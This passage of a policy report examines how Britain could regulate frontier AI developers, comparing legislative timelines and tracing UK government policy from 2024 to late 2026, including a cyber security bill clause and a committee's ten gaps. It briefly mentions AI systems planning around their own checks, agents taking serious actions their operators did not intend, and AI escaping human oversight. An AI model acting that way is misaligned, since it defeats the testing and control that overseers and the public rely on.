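All these precedents come from slower technologies. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), which proposes supervising AI developers through contracts until a statute is ready, notes that most such mechanisms work within one jurisdiction and deal with risks that people can describe in advance and whose harm they can mostly undo. It adds that an AI system may be able to read how it will be checked and plan around it.

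### From a test result to an enforceable duty

A hypothetical case shows how much the choice of legal tool matters. AISI tests a new model and finds that a person with little training can use it to take over a hospital's computer network. The government wants to require the developer to limit this ability to vetted users until the model's safeguards pass a second test.

In every version, AISI first spends six days confirming the result, the time it took to publish its findings on Mythos. The next steps depend on the law already in place.

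If a fixed statute lists the developer's duties and this one is not among them, Parliament has to pass another Act. The bill that became the product security law of 2022 took 377 days to pass, plus drafting time, for which there is no good record. By convention, the government then leaves about two months before new duties start. Parliament can move faster, as it did in July 2014, when it passed the Data Retention and Investigatory Powers Act a week after ministers announced it.

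Under an enabling act, ministers already have the power to impose the duty. They might use the ordinary procedure, which would take about as long as the product security regulations did, or an urgent one like that used for the drug ban.

The law with a pre-agreed trigger specifies the test and the result that will trigger action. Once AISI has confirmed that result, the developer has three days to reply, the same time New York will allow for an incident report. The regulator then issues a notice that takes effect immediately. Health and safety inspectors have been able to prohibit dangerous work in the same way since 1974. The employer has 21 days to appeal but must normally stop the work in the meantime.

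| Law in place | Steps, in days | Duty enforceable on day |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed statute, ordinary bill | 6 + 377 + 60 | 443 |
| Fixed statute, emergency bill | 6 + 7 | 13 |
| Enabling act, ordinary regulations | 6 + 282 + 228 | 516 |
| Enabling act, urgent order | 6 + 14 | 20 |
| Pre-agreed trigger | 6 + 3 | 9 |

Surprisingly, an enabling act with ordinary regulations is slower than a new Act. In the earlier worked example, an enabling act was worth having only if ministers could make rules within about eleven months. At the pace of the product security regulations, they would take six months longer than that. A software rule could start sooner, because those regulations had to give doorbell manufacturers time to redesign hardware. Even so, an enabling act without an urgent procedure may be of little use in an emergency.

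Both ordinary routes take more than a year. Epoch AI expects freely downloadable models to gain frontier abilities sooner than that, so a duty created by either route would start after attackers could get the same help elsewhere. The three fast routes could finish before a model's launch if the developer gave it to AISI a few weeks ahead.

The emergency bill looks almost as good as the trigger, but the table counts only from the ministers' announcement. Before announcing the 2014 Act, ministers had taken 93 days to decide how to respond to a European court ruling. With that delay, the duty in the invented case starts on day 106. MPs also had almost no time to look for mistakes, and a year later the High Court found part of the Act unlawful. An urgent order would face the same kind of delay, since a minister still has to decide to make it, perhaps against the wishes of the US government. The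 trigger's main advantage is that Parliament makes the political decision in advance, when nobody knows which company it will hurt.

The drawback is a greater risk of false alarms. Based on the earlier estimate that a month's delay to a major model might cost a large developer $110 million, a mistaken two-week order would cost about $50 million. For comparison, the Department of Health and Social Care estimated that the 2017 WannaCry attack cost the National Health Service £92 million, or roughly $120 million. On those figures, an order is worth its cost if it has more than about a 40% chance of preventing one attack of that size. That threshold could be lower if the order might save lives, and should be higher if attackers can use other models instead.

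A broad duty of care would have applied from the first day, but a court might take years to settle what it required. Attaching a trigger to the duty would avoid that wait.

### Objections to delegated power

Adaptive regulation moves decisions from Parliament to ministers and officials. MPs can still reject secondary legislation, but they hardly ever do. Some regulations take effect unless Parliament objects, and the House of Commons last voted any of these down in 1979. Urgent powers weaken scrutiny further. Ministers imposed England's first pandemic lockdown by regulation on 26 March 2020, and MPs did not debate the rules until May. Smith's complaint that the cyber security bill's wide powers got little attention fits this pattern.

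Parliament can limit the power in the Act itself. The Act can specify which developers ministers may regulate and for what purposes, require a vote in both Houses before any permanent change, and make urgent orders lapse within weeks unless Parliament approves them. For a narrow frontier law, these limits would answer most of the objection, though Parliament would still be unable to amend the changes ministers propose. A pre-agreed trigger answers the objection better than an open-ended power, because MPs can debate the test and its consequences line by line before either applies.

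Companies complain instead that a changing rule is harder to plan for than a strict one. McCray and colleagues ask whether it is fair to make companies comply with a rule that officials may soon soften or remove, and they speculate that many firms would prefer a bad rule to a changing one. Agencies also dislike reopening old decisions, because it makes them look weak and takes money from new work. In every case the researchers studied, someone outside the agency had imposed the procedure for doing so.

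Fixed dates and published criteria would answer much of this objection. If ordinary changes took effect only once a year, with several months' notice, a developer could plan its releases around them. Emergency changes could not wait for the annual date, and for those the best a law can offer is a clear trigger and a quick appeal. Frontier developers already face sudden changes, since the US government can cut off a model's foreign users overnight. The objection is strongest for smaller companies, which cannot keep lawyers watching for changes, but a high threshold would exempt most of them.

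Every revision is also an opportunity for regulatory capture. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that capture is common because a few firms care intensely about each rule while the public hardly notices. Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, add that capture can occur without corruption, when officials depend on the companies for knowledge or hope to work for them. Both pressures are especially strong in frontier AI.

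Separating the testers from the rule-makers helps most against this. If AISI had to publish its advice and the regulator had to explain any departure from it, a company would have to win over two bodies, one of them in public. Paying verifiers from a common fund would remove another channel of influence. Neither safeguard protects against a minister who wants to please an American developer to attract investment, and only Parliament or the press can do much about that.

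A regulator that cannot follow the science will revise adaptive rules badly or not at all. Britain would have an easier start than the EU, since AISI already has far more specialists than the AI Office's evaluation unit. A fee on the few developers covered could pay for more specialists, as fees on banks pay for financial regulation. Private verifiers can add staff, but the government would still need its own experts to judge whether the verifiers are any good. The law would also have to give AISI a right to the model and the records it needs, because its expertise would be wasted without them.

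McCray and colleagues found that the air quality programme's reviews had tightened some limits and relaxed others. This gives limited support to either of two common fears. People who distrust government expect rules only to tighten, since no official wants to be the one who relaxed a safeguard before a disaster, while people who distrust the companies expect lobbyists to loosen the rules steadily. Neglect may be the more common problem. Wansley (2016), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis as a Commitment Device*, attributes outdated rules to agencies' incentives to do nothing, pressure from regulated firms, and competing priorities.

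Tightening and loosening the duties call for different safeguards. Expiry dates on emergency orders keep restrictions from accumulating, because an official has to justify each order again. An exit test does too, and in the invented case it would free the developer as soon as its safeguards passed. To limit loosening, Parliament can write a minimum into the Act, such as the duty to allow testing, that ministers cannot remove by regulation. It can also require the same evidence and consultation to relax a rule as to tighten it. The American court applied roughly this principle in June 2026, when it refused to let the EPA remove the particle limit without going through the process for making a new one.

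## What the UK has done since 2024

Adaptive rules need a statute behind them, and in the summer of 2024 Britain seemed about to pass one. Labour's manifesto for that July's election promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Four months earlier, the Conservative government had listed five conditions for considering such a law. Labour set no conditions and won a large majority, but thirty months after the manifesto, ministers have still not published a bill.

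### From pledge to postponement

In the King's Speech of 17 July 2024, which set out plans for the next session of Parliament, the government said it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful models. But none of the roughly 40 bills it announced was an AI bill, and ministers said they would consult on their proposals first. The bills included a Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which at that stage did not concern frontier developers.

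In November 2024 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said a law would follow within a year. The law would make the companies' voluntary commitments binding and turn AISI into a more independent body. In a briefing, the campaign group ControlAI cites Kyle's promise and points out that the commitments are still voluntary.

Ministers repeated the promise in January 2025 in their reply to the Commons science committee's May 2024 report. According to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025), they agreed that AI needed its own legislation and said they would "shortly" publish a consultation on binding rules. They had not published it by the end of 2025.

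President Trump took office in January 2025 and revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI. In February, Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the declaration of an AI summit in Paris. The Guardian then reported that ministers had delayed the bill to stay in step with the Trump administration, because they feared that regulation would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. The bill was short, and its main provision would have required developers to hand over their largest models to AISI for testing.

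By June 2025 the government had a different reason for delay. The Guardian reported that Kyle now wanted a comprehensive bill covering copyright as well as safety, and that it would not be ready for the next King's Speech. Peers had spent the spring fighting the government over AI companies' use of copyrighted work, and ministers needed a bill in which to settle the argument. A narrow measure about a few developers therefore had to wait for the end of a dispute between the AI industry and most of Britain's writers, musicians and publishers. In 2024 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience had advised the opposite, which was to put AISI's access into law at once and work out the rest later.

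In a parliamentary debate in December 2025, published by Westminster Brief, a speaker who had once worked for the regulator Ofcom responded to the worry about investment. The speaker recalled that Britain had left the internet alone to support innovation, and argued that the result was a market of large consolidated companies with neither the variety nor the safety people had wanted. The comparison is loose, since regulation can entrench large companies too, but it shows that leaving an industry alone doesn't guarantee competition.

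The plan for compulsory testing lapsed in Keir Starmer's last months as prime minister. Ministers do not seem to have explained this publicly, and Starmer may have had no time for a contested bill before he left office. On 4 June 2026 Baroness Lloyd, a junior minister, answered a Lords debate on AI regulation. She began with AI's potential benefits for science, public services and growth, and said that these depended on people using it securely (Parallel Parliament, 2026), whereas the manifesto had addressed the companies that develop the models.

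### A new government without a technology department

Andy Burnham replaced Starmer in July 2026. On 21 July he abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which had been drafting the law. The decision drew immediate criticism (Koopman, 2026, *'Phenomenal waste of time'*). The next day, peers used an urgent question to press the government on its funding and strategy for AI and science (Saran, 2026, *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans*).

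*Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026) reports that Burnham's stated priorities that week were the cost of living, regional devolution and social care, and concludes that he had scattered technology policy across government. *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI* (Khan, 2026) adds that Burnham has said he had to be persuaded to give AI its own cabinet minister. Frontier regulation was therefore probably lost in a reorganisation that had other aims. There is little sign that Burnham weighed the draft law and rejected it.

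Abolishing the department still caused disruption. A government bill depends on officials who know the subject and can tell the parliamentary drafters what ministers want. Koopman (2026) reports in *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* that ministers admitted in September that parts of the old department had still not been placed elsewhere. The department would also have judged whether the 2024 conditions had been met.

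If the prime minister wanted a frontier law, the new arrangement could still help him get other departments to agree to it. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, now attends cabinet and works from the Cabinet Office, close to the prime minister. An AI Taskforce under Lord Vallance, a former chief scientific adviser, reports directly to Burnham.

### The pressure of autumn 2026

Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to Narayan on 4 September about the Hugging Face break-in. In the letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), she asked what incident reporting rules existed and whether the government still thought voluntary commitments were enough. She also raised a possible conflict of interest involving Matt Clifford, who had advised the previous prime minister on AI. Clifford had taken a lobbying job with Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a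 public body that funds advanced research, much of it on AI.

In *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026) told MPs on 7 September that agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI had taken serious actions their operators did not intend. He also cited AISI's measurements of how long a cyber task the best models can be relied on to finish. Since late 2024, that length had been doubling every five months. At that rate, it would have grown about 28-fold in two years, roughly the period in which ministers were promising and postponing a law. The newest models were improving even faster.

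Parliamentarians asked for very different remedies. Peers wanted emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems (Kelly, 2026, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*). More than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to support Alex Sobel's proposed ban on superintelligence, but the government replied that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The Joint Committee on Human Rights, a committee of both Houses that Sobel also chairs, called for a law covering the whole AI supply chain, enforced by a single AI regulator (*Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, 2026).

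In the same week, on 16 September, Business Quarter published the government's statement that "we should not assume" the existing framework would always be sufficient. The statement does not commit ministers to anything, but it abandons the claim that existing law will always be enough. A week later, Narayan (2026) wrote to Liam Byrne, the chair of the business committee, that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". He also denied having written to cabinet colleagues about AI regulation, and enclosed his own newspaper article as the statement of government policy.

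At Labour's conference soon afterwards, Narayan argued against a bill, partly on copyright grounds. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that Burnham promised a "new global code" for AI at the same conference, to be pursued through Britain's G20 presidency. A government can want both an international code and a national law, but ministers can point to the promised code when people ask for the law.

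On 12 October Narayan told Parliament that Britain "cannot rely solely on the companies" to assess their own risks. Rishi Sunak had said almost the same thing three years earlier. Most of the measures Narayan announced needed no legislation. Officials had used frontier AI in two pilot schemes to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in 548 collections of government code, and he urgently extended the work. He also promised a plan for responding when AI agents cause serious harm, and research on ways to verify developers' claims. In the Cabinet Office press release the same day, he told developers that they should not release a system if they could not adequately control its risks, but no British law obliges them to follow that advice.

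The reasons for not legislating have changed several times since 2024. Ministers have cited the need to consult, relations with Washington, the advantages of a bigger bill and the view that existing law is adequate, and in December 2026 Reynolds added the danger of losing access to new models. Ministers now rarely make the argument of February 2024, that a law should wait until people understand the risks better, although it still holds. Rough (2026), in *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing for MPs, notes continuing disagreement about what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them.

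### The clause in the cyber security bill

Narayan's October statement mentioned one possible change to the law. He said the government was considering how the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill could deal with cyber-attacks by AI and loss of control, meaning AI systems that escape human oversight. A week later, on 19 October, ministers tabled a new clause.

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill updates 2018 regulations on the security of essential services and extends them to data centres. Travers Smith's *The UK’s new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* explains that the newly added types of company are covered if they provide the relevant services in the UK, even if they are established abroad. Twelve regulators run the scheme, each for its own field. According to ADS Group's *Updating the UK’s cyber security regulations*, the regulators will be able to recover their full costs, and the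 bill will take effect in phases after it becomes law.

A frontier developer could come within the scheme as a critical supplier. Under the version ministers introduced in November 2025, a regulator can designate a company as a critical supplier if it directly supplies the provider of an essential service, a security incident at the company could disrupt that service, and the disruption would significantly affect the economy or daily life. OpenAI would be a direct supplier to an electricity company that paid it for a model, but not to one that bought fault-prediction software from a vendor using the model.

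Smith reads the clause broadly, as letting ministers inspect developers, require tests and impose sanctions. On this reading, it also covers developers of open-weight models that an energy company or data centre builds on. The clause would be difficult to apply to such developers. A Chinese developer that published a model for anyone to download may have no contract with the British company using it, and may not know that the company exists.

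According to Telecompaper, the government's narrower stated aim is to learn from AI security incidents. Ministers had also said they wanted near misses identified and reported. This would fill a gap, because the scheme's main reporting duty falls on the organisation whose systems suffer the incident. In the Medicare case, the Australian agency did not know about the breach for twelve weeks, and only OpenAI could have told it.

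Ministers have left most of the substance to secondary legislation, as the government's factsheet of 3 November confirms. Those regulations will have to specify which developers they cover, what those developers must report and how quickly, and when an official may demand a test. Ministers have promised to consult industry on the regulations, but do not appear to have opened a separate consultation on wider powers over AI resilience.

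The bill as introduced allows fines of up to £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for the most serious failures. If that limit applied to frontier developers, OpenAI could be fined up to about $520 million based on its 2025 revenue, a third more than the maximum under the EU's AI Act.

Smith objects that the clause came too late for proper scrutiny. The government added it at the last stage at which either House could make substantial amendments, and Smith expected Monday 26 October, seven days after ministers tabled it, to be the only real chance to examine it. That was slightly too pessimistic, since the Commons had another four weeks before it considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November. But no committee of either House went through the clause line by line as part of the bill's passage, and MPs usually get only a few hours for all the Lords' amendments together.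 The complaint is strong mainly because the clause leaves so much to ministers. A week may be enough to examine a short duty to report incidents, but not a power whose eventual reach nobody can state. The two Houses had not yet agreed the final text in early December.

### The committee's ten gaps

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee had begun its own inquiry on 13 October, six days before ministers tabled the clause. Its *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) describes the hearing, at which former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic explained the safety concerns that had led them to leave. Representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind then responded to their evidence, followed by AISI and senior officials. The committee also promised to judge the cyber bill's new protections against what it heard.

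*Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November, six days before the Commons considered the Lords' amendments, identifies ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. The table shows how far the October clause might address each one. These assessments are provisional because ministers have not written the regulations.

| Gap identified by the committee | Could the October clause fill it? |
|---|---|
| No definition of unacceptable harm or of risk thresholds | No |
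| No legal power to obtain access to models | Partly, for developers that supply essential services |
| No independent verification of safety claims | Partly, if ministers use inspections for this |
| Weak controls on training, containment and use inside the company | Possibly, if the regulations cover how a developer runs its own agents |
| No duty to provide evidence of safety before release | Possibly, for later models from a developer already designated |
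| No compulsory incident reporting | Yes, for the developers covered |
| No power to restrict or halt deployment | Doubtful; Sobel proposed a separate amendment for emergencies |
| Too few safeguards before an irreversible release | No |
| Inadequate liability and redress | No |
| Too little protection for whistleblowers | No |

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee thinks that no single remedy would be sufficient and that Britain may need five at once:

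- targeted laws against known risks
- a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm
- a framework of digital rights, with remedies for people whose rights a company infringes
- criminal penalties for misusing models to cause harm
- international cooperation, including a convention on AI safety

Some of these would change much more than others. Someone who uses a model to break into a hospital's network already commits an offence under the Computer Misuse Act, so a new crime of misuse might add little in that case. The duty to prevent harm would add the most. It resembles the general duty in the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act, but employers could judge what was reasonable from decades of factory inspections. Frontier developers would have no comparable record, so they would need a code of practice fairly soon.

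The committee also wants a regulator separate from AISI. It attributes AISI's success to voluntary cooperation and an ability to attract talented staff, and says both need protection. A company may be less willing to lend AISI its engineers if the same institute can fine it. ControlAI instead wants to make AISI the regulator, with power to enforce safety standards. That would avoid setting up a second body to compete for the same few specialists. But keeping the two separate makes it easier to see when the regulator disregards AISI's advice. On balance the committee's design looks better, provided that AISI gets a legal right to see models and does not have to rely on the goodwill of both the regulator and the companies.

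The report's breadth may be a weakness. In 2025 the government replaced a short testing bill with plans for a comprehensive one. The committee now asks for a strategy explaining how all existing and new laws fit together, and a government that wanted to delay again could easily spend a year designing it. A short bill could cover access to models, incident reporting and whistleblower protection without Parliament first having to decide how much risk is acceptable.

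The committee gives an economic argument for acting. It cites estimates that AI could make the British economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years, but says that people and businesses will not adopt it widely unless they trust it. It also sees an export market in AI assurance, the business of checking that systems are safe. The claim about trust is plausible, though more than a billion people already use AI under the present rules.

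Burnham has so far responded with principles. On 30 November he appeared before the Liaison Committee, made up mainly of the chairs of the Commons select committees. In the Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026), he called on countries to agree urgently that humans must always keep control of AI. Khan lists his other principles as transparency, independent verification, and maximising the benefits of AI while reducing its risks. He also confirmed that attackers, probably using AI, had hit the Department for Work and Pensions, and he proposed a rapid review of every department's cyber defences. He did not commit to a law. Burnham's principles and the committee's ten gaps both include independent verification, so the disagreement is largely about whether to make it compulsory.

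### The two routes compared

| | The cyber bill clause | The committee's proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Developers whose models essential services rely on | Frontier developers in general |
| Powers | Incident reporting and, on Smith's reading, inspection, compulsory testing and sanctions | Access, verification, evidence before release, incident reporting and a power to halt deployment |
| Speed | In a bill close to becoming law, but dependent on later regulations | Needs a new Act, which ministers have not promised |
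| Accountability | Ministers and twelve sector regulators | A dedicated regulator, with government answering to Parliament for the level of risk |

Whether the cyber bill covers a developer depends on who its customers are. This is sensible for protecting the electricity supply, but it is a poor way to decide which models are dangerous. A developer with no customers among essential services would not be covered, even if criminals could use its model to attack all of those services. The bill as introduced did not cover central government departments either, so an attack like the one on the Department for Work and Pensions would fall outside its main duties. A network security scheme would also do little about a model that helps someone make a pathogen. The committee's proposals start from the developer rather than its customers, and could cover all of these cases.

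The cyber bill may not bring in duties much sooner than a new bill would. If it becomes law in mid-December 2026 and its regulations take about 17 months, as the product security rules did, its duties would start in about May 2028. Suppose instead that ministers accept the committee's case and introduce a bill in July 2027. If it passed as quickly as the product security bill did, and the government then allowed two months' notice, any duties written into the Act itself would start in September 2028, only four months later. Duties left to regulations made at the same pace as the product security rules would not start until the end of 2029. Ministers could do most to shorten the wait by drafting the cyber regulations now, while the two Houses settle the bill.

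Accountability is the cyber route's greatest weakness. A single model might be used by a power station, a hospital and a water company, which answer to different regulators. If the model develops a fault, each regulator could reasonably expect another to deal with the developer. The government complained in 2024 that general-purpose models did not fit any one regulator's remit, and the clause risks writing that problem into law unless ministers name a lead regulator. ADS Group says the technology secretary's oversight was meant to keep the twelve regulators consistent, but that post was abolished with the department. British statutes normally give powers to "the Secretary of State", so another cabinet minister can take over without any change to the bill, as long as someone is clearly responsible.

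A dedicated regulator would at least give Parliament one body to question. The committee would let ministers, who answer to Parliament, decide which risks are acceptable. That is right in principle, because how much danger a country accepts is a political decision. But a minister under pressure from the US government or a large investor could set a lax limit, which the regulator would then have to enforce.

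Parliament can use both routes, and passing the clause first could help. Incident reports under the cyber bill would show a later regulator which failures were common. They would also provide evidence of how developers respond to a British legal duty, and hardly any exists now. The danger is that ministers will treat the clause as a substitute for the other route. By convention the government replies to a select committee within two months, so its response on the ten gaps is due by about 18 January 2027.
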